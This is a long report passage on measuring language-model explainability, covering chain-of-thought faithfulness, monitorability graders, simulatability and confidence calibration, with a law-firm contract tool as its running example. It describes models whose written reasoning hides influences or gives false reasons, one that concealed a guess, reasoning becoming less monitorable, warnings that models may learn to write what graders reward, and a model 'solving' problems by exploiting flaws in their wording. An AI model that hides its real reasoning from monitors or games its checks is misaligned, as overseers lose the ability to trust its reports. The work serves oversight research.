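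Young writes that Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the written steps varied substantially between tasks. Task difficulty may explain some of this variation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model can't solve a hard enough problem without writing out its steps, but that on an easy problem the text may be a justification added afterwards.

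Both tests are hard to interpret. A model that ignores the false deadline may have gone back to the lease and corrected the mistake, which is what the firm would want. A model that gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut short may have worked out the deadline internally, in the same way it would have in writing. Young describes a later method that partly avoids this problem, in which researchers make the model unlearn a step and then check its answer. All these tests require control over the chain of thought or the weights, which customers of a closed model often lack.

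### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Researchers disagree about what a low mention rate in a hint test means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it often shows only that the written reasoning is incomplete. A Transformer spreads its calculation over many internal values, and any readable account leaves most of it out. On multi-step questions, they found that many of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. Mention rates also rose, to as much as 90 percent in some settings, when they gave the models more computation per question.

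They also used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose the partner's opinion leads the tool to write at length about a missing signature, and that passage leads it to answer "no". The engineer can test this by removing the partner's opinion from the prompt but keeping the chain of thought. If the answer is still "no", the opinion worked through text that the lawyer can read, although the text never mentions the partner. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could work this way. They conclude that a chain of thought is not necessarily unfaithful because it omits a hint, but they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

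This argument weakens the hint test as a measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't solve the lawyer's problem. She can check whether a signature is really missing, but she can't tell from the text that the tool would have answered "yes" without the partner's remark. She may then present the result to the partner as an independent second opinion.

A chain of thought can also give the wrong reason, not just an incomplete one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the choice depended mostly on the show's position in the list. When the researchers moved it from the top to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses,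 about what random choice would give.

Another of their examples is a true omission. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the chain of thought did not discuss how to portray him. When the researchers replaced his name with an invented one, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeking leader. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, and the chain of thought left out this cause without stating a false one. A hint test that counts mentions would treat both examples as the same failure.

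### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure two aspects of monitorability, or how well someone can detect bad behavior by reading the chain of thought. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the text without help. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. They do not measure faithfulness, because nobody can yet read a model's internal calculation as a process of reasoning.

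An automated grader scores both from 0 to 4. The grader can be any capable language model. It receives a long prompt with definitions, a description of each score and worked examples, followed by the task and the chain of thought to grade. One set of examples asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The model's final answer is 5 in every case below:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
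|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through it in English | 4 | 4 |
| Gives complete reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but never names the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Works through the theorem, then switches to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks because all the reasoning needed for the right answer is there, even though the text later contradicts it. The grader scores only correct answers to hard problems. Emmons and colleagues excluded easy questions because the model may not need its written steps to answer them, and wrong answers because a confused chain of thought may only show that the problem was too hard for the model.

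The researchers refined the grader's prompt until its scores matched the ones they expected on a set of handmade examples. They then tested the grader on good chains of thought that they had damaged. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language cut legibility scores to between 0 and 50 percent of the maximum. Removing important steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high. These checks show that the grader detects obvious damage, but not how often its scores match human readers' judgments of ordinary text.

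Gemini 2.5 Pro graded five models from 2025, with these average scores as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

The models Gemini 2.5 Pro graded included itself and a sister model, but the results were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the grader. Where Qwen3 lost points for coverage, the grader noted that Qwen3 had apparently guessed at a crucial step and hidden the guess.

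A model can score well here and still do poorly on the hint test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98 percent for coverage, but its chains of thought omitted influential hints between 25 and 61 percent of the time in the studies by Young and Anthropic. Coverage measures whether the text is enough to reach the answer, not whether the model reached it that way. If the contract tool relied on the heading but wrote out the notice period, the deadline and a sound conclusion, it could still get full marks.

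Scores are so close to the maximum that the measure is better for detecting a decline than for ranking models. Emmons and colleagues recommend that developers run it before releasing a model but advise against training on the scores, since models might then learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

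### Predicting the answers to changed questions

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next, a property researchers call simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, a reader uses an explanation to predict the model's answer to a given question. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one answer with its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question.

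Suppose the tool answers that a tenant can leave, and gives as its reasons that the tenant gave notice by letter and had paid the rent. A reader then predicts what the tool would answer if the tenant had given notice by email, or had paid the rent a week late. Without the explanation, she might assume that an email counts as written notice, but the words "by letter" may lead her to predict a "no". An engineer runs the altered questions through the tool and scores her predictions against its answers rather than the law, so an explanation can be faithful to a tool that is wrong about emails.

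Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the result into a score called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reader predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 82 with them, the explanations removed 12 of her 30 errors, a gain of 40 percent. A negative gain means the explanations misled her.

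Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Most of the altered questions described other real cases that differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8 percent on questions about diabetes but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. No explanation can raise the score to 100 percent if the model answers inconsistently. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6 percent.

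Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five readers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The gains may depend less on self-knowledge than they appear to. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and readers still got 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what the readers learned, then, was apparently how any competent model would approach the case. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations was consistent across all five model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

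Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result from open-ended prompts. An AI agent looked for unexpected behavior in models' responses to real users' requests, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. Readers then predicted whether edits like this would change such behaviors. Those given explanations from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did no better than those who read only the original exchange, even when the reader was Claude Opus 4.8. Three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not help readers in the same kind of test either.

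A null result like this can come from the readers rather than the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models read texts and predict the labels a simpler model would give them. The simpler model was wrong on half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. Yet readers that saw only the category names scored above 70 percent on several datasets, because they made many of the same mistakes as the simpler model. Explanations added little to these scores. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that linked dentists with "D.D.S." and "teeth" scored no better than one that used words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor".

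Hiding the category names created a different problem, because the best-scoring explanation then only revealed which hidden name stood for which category and didn't explain how the model worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a baseline and testing more of the cases that the model gets wrong.

The readers in the study by Karvonen and colleagues seem to have paid attention to the explanations, however, since the explanations misled some of them. After the researchers trained the two Qwen models to explain their own behavior, the explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The results more likely conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of questions. Mayne and colleagues mostly used short profiles with a few standard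 details, whereas Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behavior in responses to open-ended prompts.

Human readers might also respond differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and language models make predictions before and after seeing an explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive.

The contract tool answers yes-or-no questions, similar to those on which explanations helped. But the lawyer most needs an explanation when an answer looks odd, which is closer to the setting where explanations didn't help. In those cases the firm can test the stated reason directly. If the tool's stated reason for a "yes" is that the rent was paid, an engineer can change the rent to unpaid, run both versions 30 times and compare the answers. Karvonen and colleagues ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each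 behavior, which cost about one to two dollars.

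## Measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A lawyer with a faithful explanation still has to decide whether the answer is right. A confidence figure helps more directly because it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. If the tool is right on 95 percent of the clauses where it reports 95 percent confidence, lawyers can skim those answers and read the other clauses in full. This only works if the figures are well calibrated, so the firm needs a way to get them and a way to check their calibration.

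### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The most immediate source is the model's token probabilities. For a one-word answer, the firm can use the probability of "Yes" directly. Longer answers need a summary of many tokens. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, multiply the probabilities together. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing language models, averages their logarithms instead:

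mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Multiplying an answer's token probabilities can give a much lower confidence score than averaging their logarithms. If an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the product is 0.36, while the average log-probability converts back to a probability of 0.95.

Measuring confidence from token probabilities requires access to log-probabilities, which some providers withhold. The method's typical failure is to mix the model's uncertainty about wording with its uncertainty about meaning. For example, a model that would never answer "no" may split its probability between "The tenant may leave early" and "Early termination is allowed", so each answer looks doubtful. A chain of thought causes the opposite problem, making the answer look too certain. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael,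 BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token probabilities for its final choice are heavily biased.

The second method is to ask the model for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests this method, asks with every question for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip. Anyone who can send a prompt can use this method, and it adds only a few tokens. But when the percentages don't match the model's accuracy, they are usually too high. They are also generated text, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that they may reflect patterns in the training data, the phrasing of the prompt, or how fluent the preceding reasoning was.

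The percentage's meaning also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated afterward, which estimates whether its answer is right. A firm could use the first to decide which clauses to send to the tool and the second to decide which answers to check.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Counting is easy for "yes" or "no" but harder for free text, where the same answer can take many forms. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, groups answers by meaning first:

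1. The software asks the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates the share of answers in each group, p(k), and combines the shares in the formula H = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k).

Suppose the firm asks the model ten times how much notice a tenant must give. Seven answers mean six months, two mean three months, and one means no notice. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. If all ten were worded differently, a method that treated each wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30, even though seven agree in meaning.

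This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on a closed model, but it takes ten requests and many comparisons per question. The grouping can also go wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date, and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. The method fails more seriously when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy is then zero, which indicates no uncertainty.

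### Three scores, worked on ten answers

Suppose the tool states a percentage for each of ten clauses, and a senior partner then marks the answers:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20 points | 0.91 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 67% | 13 points | 0.72 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 33% | 27 points | 0.88 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with more weight for fuller bins:

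ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.20, where zero is perfect. The result can change with the number of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

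Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A wrong answer at 95 percent confidence adds 0.95², or 0.90, to the total, while a right one adds 0.0025. The squared errors in the table add up to 2.51, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.251. Lower is better, and this is slightly worse than the 0.25 a tool would score by reporting 50 percent every time. The expected score is lowest when the tool reports its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, reporting 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.24, and reporting 95 percent gives 0.36.

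AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has the higher figure + half of the ties) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 16.5/24, or 0.69. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

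If an engineer corrects for overconfidence by subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, but AUROC stays at 0.69 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. An engineer can make this kind of correction with a few hundred marked answers, but no correction that keeps the order will help the lawyer tell right answers from wrong ones. Ten answers are too few for a real test, since one more mistake at 95 percent confidence would change all three scores noticeably.

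### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Subramani and colleagues show how misleading calibration can be on its own. On a task where a model is right half the time, they compare four ways of assigning confidence. The formulas above give these scores:

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to right answers, 0% to wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% to right answers, 25% to wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
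| 50% to every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A random figure from 25% to 75% | about 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

The third method is perfectly calibrated, because answers given 50 percent confidence are right 50 percent of the time. But its confidence scores would not help a lawyer with time to check only half the answers choose which ones to check. The second method separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet it has the worst ECE in the table.

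Their alternative, called Euro, scores the decisions that follow from the figures. The firm picks the confidence it requires before accepting an answer, *u*, and checks everything else. A high *u* means that accepting a wrong answer costs much more than checking a right one:

Euro = [(1 − u) × right answers accepted + u × wrong answers checked] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

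With *u* at 0.9, the firm would accept the four answers at 95 percent in the earlier table. Three of those are right, and three of the four wrong answers go to a lawyer, so Euro is 3.0/4.2, or 0.71. Checking every answer would score 3.6/4.2, or 0.86, so for work this risky the firm does worse using the tool's confidence figures than ignoring them. After the 20-point correction, no answer reaches 90 percent, so the firm would check them all and score 0.86.

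A useless method that always reports 50 percent confidence still gets a Euro score of 0.75 out of 1, averaged over all values of *u*, because accepting everything or checking everything is often a reasonable policy. A vendor's Euro score therefore means little without the score of such a baseline for comparison.

The ACUTE protocol improves confidence figures by training a small classifier, on marked examples, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Subramani and colleagues tested it on six open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, the average Euro score rose from 0.72 with raw token probabilities to 0.83 with the best version of ACUTE. On tool calls, where the model writes an instruction for another program, it rose from 0.53 to 0.88. But on summaries of scientific papers, ACUTE barely beat simple recalibration, which replaces each confidence figure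 with the past accuracy of answers in the same bin.

The method needs white-box access, so the developer could use it on a closed model but the law firm can't. The firm can instead apply simple recalibration to any confidence figure it can get. Simple recalibration scored 0.77 and 0.78 on the first two tasks, so it provided much of the benefit.

### When the same wrong answer comes back

Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning. They designed it to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and acknowledge that it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently.

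Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well agreement between a model's answers reveals its errors. They asked each question 15 times and separated errors that always had the same meaning from errors that varied. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more. If that trend holds, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

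Estimates of how often models repeat the same error vary by model and dataset. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12 percent of one small model's hallucinations were identical in all ten attempts. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested four detectors on questions about common misconceptions. All four could distinguish consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but none could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

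A second model may help, since different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent. The firm could give each clause to models from two developers and send any disagreements to a lawyer. This check would miss an error if both models had learned the same popular misunderstanding of break clauses.

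### Stated percentages in recent models

ConfidenceBench tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

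| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always reporting 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, although all of them answered more than half the questions correctly. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models in the test. Developers have since released successors to the leading models, so the scores are more useful for showing how widely models differ than for choosing a model.

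Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models reported 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. But they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. To study this pattern, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. They calculated the true chances from official American life tables. The models reported a 34.2 percent chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6 percent, and an 80.5 percent chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0 percent.

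The most extreme recent mismatch between confidence and accuracy was on very hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems, all in geometric analysis, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. Its forecasts for the 87 problems that the researchers counted averaged 61.7 percent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50 percent every time.

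The forecasts still contained information, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75 percent or more and five of the other 70, but nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The selection also made overconfidence more likely, because problems chosen on the basis of a model's predicted success will include many that are harder than it predicted. The firm would create a similar bias if it let its tool choose which contracts to review based on the tool's own confidence scores.

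### What reasoning does to confidence

Reasoning before answering generally seems to improve the calibration of the confidence percentages a model states. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, a Qwen model trained to reason had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. The two models were almost equally accurate (72.7 and 71.8 percent), so the improvement did not come simply from getting more answers right. The ordinary model had put more than 80 percent of its answers in two confidence bands, around 85 and 95 percent.

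Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the way these models consider alternatives and backtrack. Calibration improved steadily through the chain of thought and got worse when they removed those behaviors from the text. But more reasoning does not always help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

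Reasoning can make the other two kinds of confidence less reliable. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of difficult exam questions, the probability rose from 0.59 to 0.77. In the smaller model, higher log-probabilities went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

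The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on. The share of questions they answered correctly in fewer than half of their attempts fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average, so a better confidence score would not justify switching reasoning off. The firm should retest its confidence figures whenever it changes the reasoning setting.

Althoubi also tried using confidence to improve the answers, by taking a vote among eight attempts and giving more weight to the confident ones. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a simple majority vote. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, so even a confidence signal with a good AUROC may rarely change the chosen answer.

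### What further training does to calibration

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. In a much-cited plot from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, the model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before this step. A second plot showed a worse match afterward. The plots covered only one model, one kind of question and one kind of confidence, so they don't establish the general rule many people took from them, that further training ruins calibration.

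Michael and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the damage. If people prefer answers that sound sure, rewarding those answers may teach a model to report more confidence. But later results don't support a simple rule about the effect of further training. The chat models in ConfidenceBench have all had further training, and their ECE ranges from 0.067 to 0.344. Subramani and colleagues found that raw token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions were too high on multiple-choice questions but too low on tool calls and summaries. Neither study compares the same model before and after further training, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model.

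Further training can also target calibration directly. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports better calibration after training a model to state confidence that matched how often its own answers agreed with each other. Nobody has to mark the answers for this training, but a model that repeats the same mistake, which semantic entropy also misses, would learn to report high confidence in it. Training on marked answers avoids this problem but takes more work.

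### Long answers, new questions and agents

All these scores treat an answer as either right or wrong. But a letter of advice might make eight claims about a lease, seven of them true, and a confidence of 90 percent could refer to any one of them or to the whole letter. Researchers often use a cutoff to decide which answers count as correct. Subramani and colleagues counted a summary as correct if it scored at least 0.3 for word overlap with a reference summary. A fluent summary with one false statement could easily reach that score.

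Farquhar and colleagues instead split long answers into separate claims. In a test with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, software extracted 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the software calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. But it requires many extra answers, 72 for the letter about the lease if each claim gets three questions. It also can't detect omissions, such as a condition that the letter should have mentioned.

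Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. If the firm corrected its tool's confidence figures using easy residential leases, where models tend to be underconfident, the correction would raise those figures. Using the same correction on difficult shipping contracts would make overconfidence worse. Classifiers trained to spot errors have a similar problem. In the study by Tan and colleagues, they usually did worse on a dataset they had not seen in training. The firm therefore needs enough marked answers for each type of contract to check the high-confidence ones separately.

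Matching confidence to accuracy is even harder to measure for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Suppose an agent searches the firm's files, picks out the leases that end next year, calculates the notice dates and drafts letters to the landlords. If each of 20 steps had a 98 percent chance of being right and errors were independent, the whole run would be free of errors only 67 percent of the time. But errors in a run are not independent. A wrong date at step 3 can spoil every later step, or the agent may notice and fix it at step 10. Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step could therefore give too low or too high a figure for the whole run.

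One alternative is to ask the model for a single forecast of success before it starts, as Khaitan and colleagues did before their model spent up to three weeks working on its problems. Their test of success was unusually clear because a computer program could check the formal proofs, but they still had to exclude five problems with unclear or faulty wording, including two that the model had "solved" by exploiting conditions missing from the question. Most office work has no such test, so the firm would have to define success before the run, for example as finding every qualifying lease and getting every notice date right. It would then have to compare the agent's forecasts with the results of many runs.

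## Why the largest models are hard to measure from outside

The law firm can time its lawyers, mark the tool's answers and ask the model for a percentage, but many other tests need something the developer keeps to itself. Outsiders face two obstacles, and people often call both "opacity". One is secrecy, because the developer chooses not to share the training data, the weights and the full chain of thought. The other is complexity, because nobody, including the developer, can yet tell how a network reached an answer by reading its hundreds of billions of weights. Even if the developer released everything, the complexity would remain until researchers found better methods.

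Hohensinner and colleagues report that the major developers keep the origins of their training data secret for economic and proprietary reasons. Disclosure would still leave a lot unexplained. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to finish it. Even someone with both the data and the weights would need a way to link an answer to the texts behind it, and researchers are still trying to develop one.

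Secrecy gets in the way of most kinds of metric, complexity affects fewer, and neither stops the firm from studying its own lawyers:

| Metrics | Access needed | What OpenAI and Anthropic offered for their closed models in November 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User studies | The finished tool | Full use, for a fee | Neither |
| Disclosure scores | The developer's documents | Whatever each company publishes | Secrecy |
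| Attribution | Many queries with log-probabilities, or the weights | Queries, but no log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra | Secrecy |
| Internal features | Weights and internal activity | Nothing | Secrecy and complexity |
| Written reasoning | The full chain of thought and a way to edit it | A summary | Secrecy and complexity |
| Confidence | Queries for stated percentages and repeated answers, log-probabilities for token probabilities | Queries, plus log-probabilities from some OpenAI models with reasoning off | Secrecy, for token probabilities |

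### What customers can get from closed models

Log-probabilities have become harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists them as unsupported in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells customers to stop requesting log-probabilities from any model in the GPT-6 family unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol does not allow that either, but GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. However, Althoubi's results with Qwen3 suggest that log-probabilities obtained with reasoning off may not carry over to the same model with reasoning on. Anthropic has historically not returned log-probabilities for Claude.

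Customers have already had to change their methods because of this. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who had to stop using log-probabilities after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to score confidence. Auditing software has the same problem. The tool that Lucas and colleagues built displays each token's log-probability so that a compliance officer who can't program can see where a model was unsure, but it couldn't do this for GPT-6 Astra.

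Customers don't see the full chain of thought either. No setting returns it for Claude, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the model's reasoning. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no readable reasoning by default, and customers who ask for it get a summary written by a different model. Some Claude models may also refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the full text and sends a summary only on request.

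Both companies bill for the hidden text, and OpenAI reports its length. The firm may know that the model wrote 8,000 tokens before answering "yes" but see only a 200-token summary. Both companies can also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software returns with the next request so the model can continue from it. The firm may then store the complete chain of thought on its own computers in a form its engineers can't read.

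### Tests that score the summary

A test of written reasoning on one of these models measures the model and the summarizer together. In the earlier hint test example, 24 of 60 chains of thought mentioned the senior partner, a rate of 40 percent. If the summarizer leaves the partner out of 9 of those 24, the rate falls to 25 percent, and the firm can't tell whether the model or the summarizer is responsible. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing remark about the partner's opinion may not look like a key idea, even though that opinion changed the answer.

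Sometimes the summary is empty, as users of the o3 model reported in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. According to a reply, OpenAI had reversed the change responsible, but some users still had the problem afterward. An automated grader that counts an empty summary as a failure to mention the hint would make the model look less faithful than it is.

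A summary can also make reasoning look more legible than it is. On the legibility scale from Emmons and colleagues, a gibberish chain of thought scores 0, but a clear English summary of it could score 4. This makes it hard for outsiders to investigate OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable.

Researchers can't run tests that cut or corrupt a model's reasoning unless they can edit it. If a customer writes text into Claude's hidden reasoning, Anthropic's server ignores it and rebuilds the original from the encrypted copy. With GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI removes saved reasoning if the customer edits the conversation that came before it. Researchers can run these tests on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which provide the full chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says this text is meant for analysis and safety research,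 and advises against showing it to end users because it might contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. But a result for gpt-oss doesn't establish how faithful GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is.

### The cost of deleting one token at a time

Deletion tests need only queries, so secrecy doesn't rule them out, but long documents make them expensive. Suppose the firm sends a whole contract file of 50,000 tokens and wants to know which tokens led to the "yes". Deleting one token at a time takes 50,000 further calls of about 50,000 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens in total. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for the model, lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens, so explaining this one answer would cost about $25,000 before any charge for output. OpenAI discounts text that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt, but on average only half the file comes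 before the deleted token, so the discount could reduce the cost to about $14,000 at best. A customer on the lowest usage tier, which allows a million tokens a minute, would also wait almost 42 hours for the results.

The missing log-probabilities make this much worse. With them, one call could show that a deletion lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.94 to 0.91. Because each call returns only "yes" or "no", the engineer has to repeat it to estimate the probability. Twenty runs per deletion would cost half a million dollars at the standard price. If the true probability were 0.90, the estimate would still have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, more than the effect of most single words.

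An engineer with access to the model's weights could instead use a gradient method, which scores every token in one forward and one backward pass through the network. This method would have its own errors, but it would take only about as much computation as a few ordinary calls.

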